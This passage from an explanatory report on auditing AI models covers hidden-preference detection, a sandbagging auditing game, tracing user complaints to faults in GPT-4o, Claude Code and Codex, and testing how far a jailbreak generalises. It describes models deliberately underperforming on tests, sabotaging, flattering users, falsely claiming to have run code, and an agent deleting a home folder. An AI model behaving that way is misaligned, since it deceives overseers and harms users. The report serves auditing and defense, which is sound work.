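The method compares the suspect model with the original model it was made from. Even on unrelated questions, the two assign slightly different probabilities to each possible next word. The researchers freeze the original model and attach a cartridge, a small set of adjustable numbers that acts like a short text placed before every conversation. They train the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary instructions so that the original model plus the cartridge predicts words as the suspect model does. The cartridge is too small to reproduce every difference, so it mostly captures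 the strongest consistent one, which in these experiments was the hidden preference.

The auditors question the original model with the cartridge attached instead of the suspect model, because the preference shows much more openly there. Petri's success rate rose from 37% to 70% for owls and from 33% to 100% for Fanta. The AuditBench auditor's rates rose to 30% for owls and 67% for Fanta. Training a complete copy of the suspect model worked much less well, and Petri found the preference in only 17% of sessions for owls and 47% for Fanta. The researchers think a larger copy has room to reproduce the concealment along with the preference. Cartridge size matters for the same reason, and a middle size worked best of the five they tried.

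The gains were smaller with Qwen3, a model from another family, where Petri's score rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta. The researchers expect weaker results for faults that arise in other ways, because they had implanted these preferences by a technique that closely matches the way a cartridge works. The auditor also needs both the original model and the suspect model's word probabilities. The company in the example might be able to get both, but a journalist testing a commercial chatbot could not.

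### Knowing the kind of misbehavior and still choosing wrongly

A human team did much worse with a similar amount of information. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams of researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI. A model sandbags when it hides its real abilities in a test, for example so that its developer believes it can't help with a cyberattack. One team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were harmless decoys. The auditing team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

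The auditors knew the kind of misbehavior, the tests on which it might occur, and every model's scores. They had access to the models, including their internal workings, and to a weaker model they knew to be honest. Under the rules, they got no information about how the other team had made the models and could not try to work out which original model each one came from. A developer auditing its own model would normally be able to compare it with the original.

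In the first phase, the team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring internal signs of deception. It judged one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would get two and a half right on average. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three non-sandbagging decoys and at 25% for Cedar, a sandbagger. The team described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed".

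Knowing what to look for didn't help, and more hours of reading transcripts would not have helped either, because the available evidence hardly distinguished a sandbagging model from an honest one. Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like honest errors. The decoys had odd but harmless habits that looked suspicious, such as using double negatives or switching languages in the middle of a thought. In the terms of the previous section, most of the evidence had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the evidence that seemed informative was often misleading.

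The team needed a test that would give different results under the two explanations. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. A single worked example of a correct answer restored Cedar's hidden ability, and the team raised its estimate for Cedar to 96%. The team also cleared one of the decoys. But the training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The team ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking tasks, where the other sandbagger was underperforming, and lowered its estimate for that model to 49%. It finished with two correct judgments out of five.

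Reading transcripts and varying prompts had mostly worked in an easier practice game, where the opposing team made only a token effort to deceive. The games involved only ten models and one auditing team, too few to estimate a detection rate. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, also point out in a commentary that the task differed from searching for an unknown goal. The auditors had a hypothesis from the start and needed to weigh the evidence for and against it.

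Real auditors can end up in the same position. Suppose a developer notices that a new model scores worse on a hacking test than its other abilities would suggest. This output statistic could be a sign of sandbagging, but the model could also just be bad at hacking. A complaint or leaked transcript showing the model doing the task well would do far more to settle the question than another week of studying the test scores.

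Openly hostile models are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditor work together to examine models, including three trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

### From implanted behaviors to natural ones

All the success rates so far come from behaviors that researchers implanted, so they are a limited guide to auditing real models. Most of these experiments involved a single fault that was certain to be present, and the researchers could check the answer. A real model may have several faults or none of the suspected kind. Petri's instructions in the owl experiment included the fact that the model had a hidden preference, whereas an auditor working from a complaint or news story can't be sure that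 the suspected fault exists.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which discusses how to evaluate interpretability tools, notes that results on implanted behaviors can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model. It is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviors will also help with natural ones. Taylor and Bloom think real sandbagging could be easier to catch than the sandbagging they implanted, because a model might have to reason about it in writing that auditors can read. It could also be harder, because a model that reasons might adapt to the auditors' methods.

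Implanted behaviors may also be unusually narrow. Ordinary training data would rarely contain anything like Lamerton and Roger's near misses, so a natural fault might appear in more situations and be easier to find by chance. The evidence for this is mixed. At level 5, Petri exposed the variant without near misses more often than the main model of the same size (70% of runs against 50%), but the fixed prompts exposed it less often (7% of answers against 13%). At levels 1 to 3, the fixed prompts exposed neither model.

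So an auditor looking for a natural fault shouldn't expect to succeed 5% of the time by knowing who benefits from it, or 33% of the time by knowing the kind of bias. The reasons some facts helped more than others are more likely to carry over to natural faults. For example, an auditor can't act out a trigger when part of it is missing, whether somebody implanted the fault or it arose by accident.

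Two recent studies included behaviors that nobody had deliberately implanted. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave Petri different background material and measured how strongly it drew out three kinds of misbehavior in models working on software. All the auditors had a description of the behavior. Some also received a summary of a test for similar behavior and transcripts of the same target model taking it, much like an incident report with logs attached.

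For reward hacking, giving auditors the transcripts and the summary raised the average score in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of the increase remained when the researchers left out the transcripts. The summary apparently gave the auditor a better idea of what kind of situation to create, and most auditors got little more from the individual cases. With a differently worded description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores by the researchers' own grading. The transcripts had no consistent effect on scores for the other two behaviors, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user who wants a bad change to the code.

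Extra material could also make an audit less effective. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor a real software project, the reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. They suggest that the project may have limited the auditor's imagination, or that the target model behaved better in a more realistic setting. These results come from AI auditors that were shown transcripts in one simple way, and a person might make better use of the transcripts. Still, anyone who passes on a set of logs should add a paragraph about the conditions that seemed to matter.

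*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which the auditor knows what the model does but not when. For example, a user may have saved a disturbing answer but lost the conversation that led to it. The researchers write a few hundred blatant examples of the behavior and train the target model on them, letting only a small part of its parameters change. A model that already has the behavior under some unknown condition picks it up more readily than one that has to learn it from scratch.

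The researchers first tried this on five pairs of models. In each pair, only one model had an implanted behavior with a hidden trigger. Ten common ways of coaxing out hidden behavior, with 100 answers each, did not distinguish the two models, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished them in all five pairs. On seven AuditBench models, the differences were clear even when the examples were only related to the implanted behavior and didn't match it exactly, so an auditor could start from a rough complaint.

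The method also worked on a naturally occurring fault. The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't, but the researchers' ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this. When they trained only 5% of the adjustable parameters on examples of the false claim, the model reached 64% of the score it reached when they trained all of them. The equivalent figure was 0% for two comparison behaviors, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Other researchers had already run a large automated search for prompts that trigger each of the three behaviors, and had found such prompts only for the false claims about code.

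This method requires permission to train the model, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. It also doesn't reveal the trigger. But if a complaint doesn't include the conversation, an auditor could use the method to decide whether a large search for one is worthwhile.

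## User complaints: from a vague report to a test

Few complaints are as specific as "keeps recommending Fanta". *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) describes a poll by the technology site Android Authority in which more than 60% of over 1,200 respondents said Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. An auditor can't write a test from that result, because it doesn't specify a behavior, version or task.

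To turn complaints into a test, an auditor groups them, identifies the model version and date, and gets the full conversations. The auditor then reproduces the behavior many times, varies one element at a time, writes a test, and compares the model's failure rate on it with the previous version's.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

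Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

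Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model before launch said it felt "slightly off". They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI decided that the positive results from users outweighed these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Willison (2025) considers it the biggest mistake in the case. It is hard to block a launch because of a feeling, but OpenAI could have collected the conversations that had felt wrong and built a test from them.

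OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users described the behavior, and their complaints within days of the release gave a rough start date. They could not easily name the version, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it, but OpenAI could identify the version from its own release records. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish how often the model was sycophantic.

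Finding the cause took more work, and OpenAI offered only an early assessment. Several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. One was a new reward signal, a score that training uses to make some answers more likely than others. It came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

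OpenAI could restore the old version without knowing what triggered the sycophancy, how often it occurred or what caused it, but it needed to know these things to prevent a recurrence. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

### From complaint to test, step by step

Complaints about model behavior arrive mixed with many others, so an auditor has to group them. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), which linked negative reviews of a chatbot app to the version each user had, found complaints about content filters, login trouble, advertisements, poor memory and worse conversation. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) found that after a model release, Reddit users complained about missing features and lost access as well as worse answers. For GPT-4o, an auditor would set aside the login problems and group "it loved my terrible business plan"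 with "it agreed that everyone else is wrong", because both describe a model that is too eager to agree.

Users can describe a behavior correctly even when they misunderstand its cause. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined reviews of the companion chatbot Replika in which users reported that it had sexually harassed them. Some believed that a real person was writing the messages. An auditor who dismissed their reviews for that reason would have lost good evidence of the harassment.

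**Establishing the version and date.** Users don't always know which model answered them. In August 2026, some ChatGPT users selected GPT-5.6 but got answers from the smaller GPT-5.5-mini. In the forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, one of them gave the request's ID, the time to the second, and which models were requested and used. This gave OpenAI a specific request to look up. Another user wrote only that the answers came instantly and were full of errors. That user may have had the same problem, in which case an auditor who tested GPT-5.6 in response would have tested the wrong model.

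Even a well-documented group of complaints can include some caused by a fault and others caused by a deliberate policy. In a related thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a staff member explained that OpenAI may temporarily limit access to some models because of activity on an account.

To investigate a complaint, the auditor needs every message in the conversation, along with the user's settings and any stored memories or files. Without them, the auditor can only guess what triggered the behavior. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) discusses a user's post about dense, tiring prose from OpenAI's Astra model. The post included neither full prompts nor outputs, so a reader could not tell whether the model, the topic or the instructions made the prose dense.

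An intermittent fault may take many runs to reproduce. In *Regression*, a post about apps built on GPT-5.5, a developer describes replies that contained the same text twice. This happened in about 12% of opening replies in real use, and in up to 87% for certain prompts. At 12%, a single test would miss the fault 88% of the time. The developer ran the same prompt and code 30 times on each of several models, which gives a 98% chance of seeing a 12% fault at least once. Output length confirmed the result, as normal openings used about 77 to 93 tokens (short pieces of text) and doubled ones used 130 to 258.

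An auditor can test a complaint by varying one element of the conversation at a time. Suppose GPT-4o praises a user's plan to sell ice cream by mail. The auditor can send the same plan again as a stranger's idea, changing nothing else. If the praise disappears, the model was responding to whose plan it was. Later runs could restore the original wording and either turn off memory or add a request for criticism. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes a comparison that changed two things at once. A reviewer liked the fiction Astra wrote with a writing add-on but found the popular science it wrote without one repetitive. Either the add-on or the type of writing could explain the difference.

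To write the test, the auditor needs a fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule. A test for sycophancy might contain 100 plans, each with one serious flaw, and count how often the model fails to mention the flaw. It should also include sound plans, or a model that criticizes everything would get a perfect score. Someone should read the responses marked as failures before trusting the count. When OpenAI investigated a score for hateful content in its tests of GPT-5.5, it found that the result came from requests to translate such content, which did not violate its policies.

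**Comparing with the previous version.** Testing the old version too matters because users can become less satisfied with a model that hasn't changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyzed votes in which people compare the answers of two anonymous models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of English-language votes for "both are bad" rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. Suppose the new model misses the flaw in 30 of the 100 plans and the old one in 10. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

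A user can also be right that a model got worse at something even though its average score improved. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had successive models judge whether documents matched a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had gotten right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls such cases negative flips. To find them, an auditor has to run the same prompts on both versions and compare the answers one by one.

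### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

The GPT-4o complaints concerned one change that reached users within two days. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for about six weeks of what InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls "wildly different symptoms". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

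| Change | In effect | Main condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | The user kept the default | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | The session had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Anthropic told the model to keep its messages short | April 16 to April 20 | The user had one of three affected models | Worse code |

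Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests and staff use did not reproduce the problems. The deletion bug was especially hard to find because an auditor who started a new session and worked without a break would never trigger it, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause.

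Grouping these complaints only by symptom would have misled an auditor. "Less intelligent" and "forgetful" had different causes, though they sound like one problem. Anthropic believes the deletion bug also explains complaints about users reaching their usage limits too quickly, which sound like a billing matter. An auditor would do better to record the date, model, software version and length of any break, then look for symptoms that share one of these conditions. Dates alone might have revealed fewer complaints from April 10 to 16, when none of the changes was in effect for users who had installed the fix.

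To find the harmful instruction, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for two models. Weeks of earlier testing had shown no decline, and a little arithmetic suggests how easily that can happen. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of tasks that the model solves without and with the instruction. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks needed for each version is about

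n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67% would take about 3,800 tasks per version. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number a lot. If the model solved 5% of all tasks only without the instruction and 2% only with it, about 600 tasks would be enough.

Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending reports through the feedback command or posting specific, reproducible examples. It also plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

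The history of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, shows why the exact version matters. In October 2025 the Codex team investigated complaints of declining quality. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several smaller problems and shifts in behavior, but no single large cause. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch) reports another fault that had been present since October 1 and remained after the investigation. Programs that Codex started could receive different settings from those on the user's computer. Fitch says this produced no obvious error message and happened only in the released version, on computers set up in certain ways. On January 8, 2026, Fitch sent OpenAI the cause, a way to reproduce the fault and measurements of its effect, and he dates the fix to the next day.

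A few complaints can be enough if the behavior is unmistakable. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The users didn't know why, but OpenAI found that the deletions were most common when Codex had full access to the computer without protective isolation. The model would try to redefine the location of the user's home folder to create a temporary one, then delete the real home folder by mistake. An auditor who knows this can recreate the conditions on a disposable machine.

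### From an overfamiliar tone to goblins

Some complaints lead to a fault that the users did not describe. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. These complaints prompted a check of the model's verbal habits, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked the investigators to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

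The investigators had replaced a vague impression of tone with a count of goblin mentions, which a computer could do, though it doesn't measure overfamiliarity. The habit of mentioning goblins did not seem alarming until it grew stronger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Goblin mentions were therefore about 27 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in ChatGPT's responses overall.

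OpenAI next compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with goblins or gremlins. As training progressed, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concluded that a habit rewarded in one setting had spread to others. Testing only the Nerdy setting would have revealed the habit quickly but not how far it had spread.

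### What a large collection of reviews can show

Auditors outside a company can't read its support messages, but they can read app reviews. *My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025) collected about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps from 2022 to 2024. A keyword search for mentions of AI features left 350,000, and a second search for phrases such as "made up" left 20,000. Two researchers read 1,000 of these and confirmed that 350 described a hallucination, meaning false or nonsensical output in the form of a proper answer.

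The paper puts the prevalence of hallucination reports at 1.75%, or 350 of 20,000 reviews. This counts the 19,000 unread reviews as containing none, so 1.75% is a minimum. Of the 1,000 reviews the researchers read, 35% described a hallucination. The paper describes those 1,000 both as a random sample and as the reviews its algorithm ranked highest. If they were random, the full 20,000 would contain about 7,000 reports, and if they were the highest-ranked, the number is probably between 350 and 7,000. Neither percentage measures how often the apps make mistakes, because the researchers did not count answers that led to no review.

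The types of error are more useful to an auditor. Wrong facts made up 38% of the confirmed reports, nonsensical or irrelevant answers 25%, and invented details 15%. An auditor could write test questions for each type. The reports had an average rating of 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI features. But the ranking algorithm gave extra weight to negative language and low ratings, so this selection may account for some of the difference.

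### What complaints leave out

The number of complaints depends on more than the number of faults:

complaints = conversations × fault rate × share of users who notice × share of those who report it

Suppose the assistant in the Northmere example has ten million conversations a day, and the fault appears in one of every 5,000, or 2,000 a day. If 1% of the affected users notice the missing fees and 1% of those complain, the company receives one complaint every five days. If the assistant printed its answer twice in the same number of conversations, every affected user would notice, and at the same complaint rate the company would receive 20 complaints a day. A developer who dealt with the most frequent complaints first would fix the repeated text and leave the missing fees.

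Users are also unlikely to complain about harm they enjoy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

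These preferences help explain why the A/B tests of GPT-4o gave no warning. The tests measured whether users liked the answers, and many people like flattery. Complaints could still expose the problem because they don't average everyone's opinion. With hundreds of millions of users, even a small minority who recognized and disliked the flattery could produce many complaints. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users no longer trusted ChatGPT's feedback, while others valued its validation as emotional support.

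Some harms prevent users from recognizing them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports, 95 from the users themselves and 90 from other people. Loss of insight, in which a person can't recognize that their beliefs are false, appeared in 22% of the first-hand reports and 60% of the second-hand ones. The two groups of reports describe different people, and a user who lacks insight is unlikely to file a report, so the first figure probably understates the problem. But users also know about things that others miss, such as compulsive use, which appeared in 21% of first-hand reports and only 4% of second-hand ones. An auditor looking for this kind of harm should therefore seek reports from relatives and friends as well as users.

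Other people never report what they notice, or report it where the auditor isn't looking. Massenon and colleagues, for example, read only English-language reviews. A survey can reach some of the people who would not complain on their own, though it still misses errors they never noticed. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 38 of 170 written answers about frustrations with AI assistants mentioned hallucinations, one of the two most common themes along with censorship.

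To find those errors, an auditor has to check conversations that nobody complained about. In the Northmere case, the auditor could take 200 ordinary fund comparisons and check each answer against the funds' published fees. The result wouldn't depend on whether the customers were satisfied.

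## A single jailbreak: finding out how far it reaches

An auditor investigating a complaint has to find an input that reproduces the problem, but a jailbreak already includes one. Suppose somebody posts an input that gets an AI assistant to write an email impersonating a bank, which the developer forbids. If the auditor runs the input and gets such an email, that proves the safeguard can fail on this input.

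The post doesn't show how often the input works. If it worked on the only attempt, the auditor can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 5%, because at any lower rate a single attempt would succeed less than 5% of the time. But if the poster made 200 attempts and showed only a successful one, the rate could be as low as 1 in 3,900.

The auditor also can't tell from the post whether the same approach would make the assistant help with a burglary, or whether another company's assistant would write the email. The auditor can learn even less about what the assistant does when nobody is trying to get around its safeguards, since provocative prompts are a poor guide to ordinary use, as Williams and colleagues found. A jailbreak is therefore a strong lead for an auditor investigating misuse but a weak lead for one looking for unprompted misbehavior. For example, an assistant that resists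 every known jailbreak could still hide the fees when a customer compares funds.

### Testing the reach of a jailbreak

Before changing anything, the auditor should run the exact input about 30 times. If it works 12 times, the true success rate is probably between 25% and 58%. The auditor should also ask for the email 30 times without the rest of the jailbreak. If the assistant writes it nearly as often, the jailbreak adds little, and the real fault is that the assistant has hardly any safeguard against this request.

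**Other subjects.** The auditor can keep the jailbreak and replace the request for the email with 20 other forbidden requests from different parts of the developer's rules. Each request is run 10 times with the jailbreak and 10 times without it. If the jailbreak worked 40% of the time on a new subject, it would fail 10 times in a row only 0.6% of the time, so ten refusals are good evidence that it works less well there. They don't show that it never works, because a jailbreak that works 5% of the time would still fail 10 times in a row 60% of the time.

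**Rewordings.** Next, the auditor can keep the request and the general approach but change the words, for example by running 20 rewordings 10 times each. If only the original wording works, the fault may be narrow enough to fix by blocking a phrase, but blocking it would achieve little if most rewordings work. Even if the posted wording rarely works, a rewording can work far more often, as with the question about xenophobic attitudes that Angell and colleagues tested.

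**Other models.** *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested six jailbreak strategies on three models, and 17 of the 18 combinations worked at least some of the time. The exception was a strategy that never worked on GPT-4o but did work on the other two models, which are smaller. This is evidence that strategies often work across models, but a particular posted input may not, since some of the strategies adjust their wording to the model under attack. The same filter also checked the inputs to all three models. An auditor should find out which other products share a filter with the one in the post, because an input that gets past the filter in one product may get past it in the others.

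If the auditor runs the original input 30 times on each of three other models, the whole set of tests takes 750 runs. After the developer releases a fix, the auditor should repeat the tests on the new version, including the rewordings and the other subjects.

### Why security researchers start from known bugs

Software security researchers have long seen fixes that stop one attack but leave similar ones working, so they often begin with a variant search, which looks for flaws similar to a known one. Much of the evidence for this practice comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. The team also tracks zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them.

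*A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) found that 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Stone (2022) counted 18 zero-days by June 15, 2022, of which at least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. For all of 2022, variants made up 17 of 41 zero-days, or 41%, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. They were still a large share even though the total had fallen from 69 in 2021, as The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* reports.

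These figures show that many exploited flaws had a known relative, but not that most known flaws have an undiscovered one. Developers fix far more flaws each year than the 17 that led to a detected variant in 2022, so an auditor who checks the relatives of a randomly chosen fixed flaw should usually expect to find nothing. The figures also cover only detected attacks, and attacks that resemble earlier ones may be easier to detect.

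Most of the variants Stone examined existed because the original patch was incomplete. Four of the zero-days from the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited in 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *Google* report. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, attributes this to attackers taking the path of least resistance. An attacker who has studied the old flaw and read the patch has already done most of the work.

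A complete fix can fail too. Stone (2022) describes a flaw that developers fully patched in 2013 but that later came back, and attackers exploited it in 2022. The flaws in Beer's post affected phones with Mali graphics chips. The supplier had fixed the flaws, but the fixes had not reached phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo or Google itself.

The fix for a jailbreak could fail in several ways. A filter might catch the posted wording but miss rewordings, later training might undo the fix, or a company that built its own product on the model might still be running the old version. The auditor should therefore keep the jailbreak and its variants in a permanent test set and run them after every update and on each product that uses the model.

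Google later gave variant search to an AI agent called Big Sleep. In 2024 this agent, built around the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for the developers to fix it before release. Willison (2024), in *1st November 2024*, singles out the insight that language models are well suited to checking for variants of known flaws. In the post Willison quotes, Google explains that it started the project because variants kept turning up in real attacks, automated testing with random inputs was not catching them, and attackers could find them by hand with reasonable effort. Starting from a patched flaw gives an agent a specific pattern to look for, so it doesn't have to decide what to look for, as it would if told only to find something wrong.

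### How much a description helps

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a security benchmark that shows how much each piece of information about a flaw helps an AI agent. It contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects, all found by Google's automated testing service, which feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the unfixed version of the program but not the fixed one, which ensures that it has reproduced the flaw in question and not some other one.

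The researchers gave agents four amounts of information. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the model they tested at every level.

| Level | What the agent receives | Real situation it resembles | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's code before the fix | An open search | 3.5% |
| 1 | The code and a written description of the flaw | A public report without a working example | 9.4% |
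| 2 | All of this and a crash trace, which lists the functions and lines involved | A report with the exact location | 13.1% |
| 3 | All of this, the fix and the corrected code | A published fix that many users haven't installed | 17.1% |

The descriptions, which had a median length of 24 words, made the agent 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Every added piece of information helped, unlike in the experiment with secretly loyal models. All of it together raised the success rate by a factor of 4.9, far less than the factors of 100 and 10,000 in the backup example.

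The main reason is that GPT-4.1 often couldn't build the right input even when it had located the flaw. Given a description of the flaw, it succeeded in 43.5% of cases when the known crashing input was shorter than 10 bytes, but in only 5.4% when it was between 100 and 1,000 bytes. A lead helps an agent locate a flaw faster, but this is of little use if the agent can't then build an input that triggers it.

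The Level 0 results also understate what the agents found, because they got credit only for the flaw the researchers had in mind. Agents that received only the code found slightly more flaws of other kinds. When Wang and colleagues ran an open search of current versions of 431 projects, GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22. An auditor who follows a description closely may therefore miss unrelated flaws that an open search would have found.

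Agents also found related flaws by accident. While trying to reproduce old flaws, they produced 759 inputs that crashed the patched versions of the software. These inputs led the researchers to 18 incomplete fixes and nine unreported flaws. The unreported flaws had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days. An auditor testing rewordings of a jailbreak should keep any that succeed in an unexpected way, since they may have exposed another flaw.

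The best agent given a description scored 22% in the original study. Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now report more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst. Depthfirst argues that differences near the top mean little, partly because some of the remaining failures come from problems with the benchmark, such as descriptions that don't match the recorded flaw. Epoch AI, a research organization, likewise found that scores on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos with GPT-5.5 were too close to the maximum to show how much better Mythos was at developing attacks.

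An agent that succeeds more than 90% of the time with a description can't gain much from a crash trace or a fix. It is now more informative to compare the code alone with the code plus a description. But depthfirst notes that companies still mostly publish results with the description, so we can't tell from their scores whether those 24 words still help as much as they did for GPT-4.1.

Two other benchmarks cover more of the work. *BountyBench* (2025) uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. It also varies how much the agent is told, with tasks ranging from an open search to exploiting one specific flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) had agents find a flaw, prove it with a working input and then fix it, using 920 flaws from 139 projects. The agents were good at writing fixes but still struggled to find and prove flaws.

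An auditor with a jailbreak already has the working input, which is the hard part for these agents, but lacks the 24-word description. That description would explain which feature of the input gets past the safeguard and which other inputs share it. The fix is also likely to be harder than in ordinary software.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

An agent in CyberGym can read the description, search the code for the function it names and see what the function does. Nobody can read a language model this way, because it contains no written rule against impersonating banks. Even white-box access gives an auditor only a partial understanding of the model. To find related jailbreaks, auditors have to try inputs, and they can't check the code for any they missed.

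A jailbreak also has no single line of code to correct, whereas half of the fixes in CyberGym changed seven lines or fewer, usually in one file. To decide whether two crashes had the same cause, Wang and colleagues compared the crash reports and then inspected similar cases by hand. An auditor with two jailbreaks has no crash reports to compare. The auditor can test whether a fix for the first also stops the second, but a broad fix could stop two unrelated jailbreaks, and a narrow fix could miss a closely related one.

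Success is also harder to recognize. The programs in CyberGym contain automatic checks that stop them when a memory error occurs, so a crash is clear evidence of success. With a jailbreak, somebody has to judge each answer. An auditor testing a fix also needs many runs, while a software tester may need only one.

The biggest difference may be in the side effects of a fix. A software fix can also break something, so Shi and colleagues run tests written by the program's own developers. Even for software, suitable tests were hard to find. In the first round of building the benchmark, experts rejected 26% of the cases that reached the final check, for reasons such as failing tests or tests that covered too little of the affected code. No collection of tests can cover everything people ask a general assistant to do. For example, a model trained to refuse emails that impersonate a bank might start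 refusing to help a real bank write to its customers.

The comparison works better for the ordinary software around a model. Some filters are lists of text patterns, which a developer can read and check for gaps. But a filter can also be a language model, and then it is as hard to inspect as the model it protects.

### Building a defense from a few examples

Peng and colleagues tested whether a developer could use a few jailbreaks to block similar ones too. The experiment dates from 2024 and its models are old, but its design closely matches the questions an auditor has to ask about a fix. Each of the six jailbreak strategies had a set of ordinary attacks and a set of variants withheld from the defense. The tests also used different forbidden requests from the examples, so a defense could not succeed by memorizing subjects.

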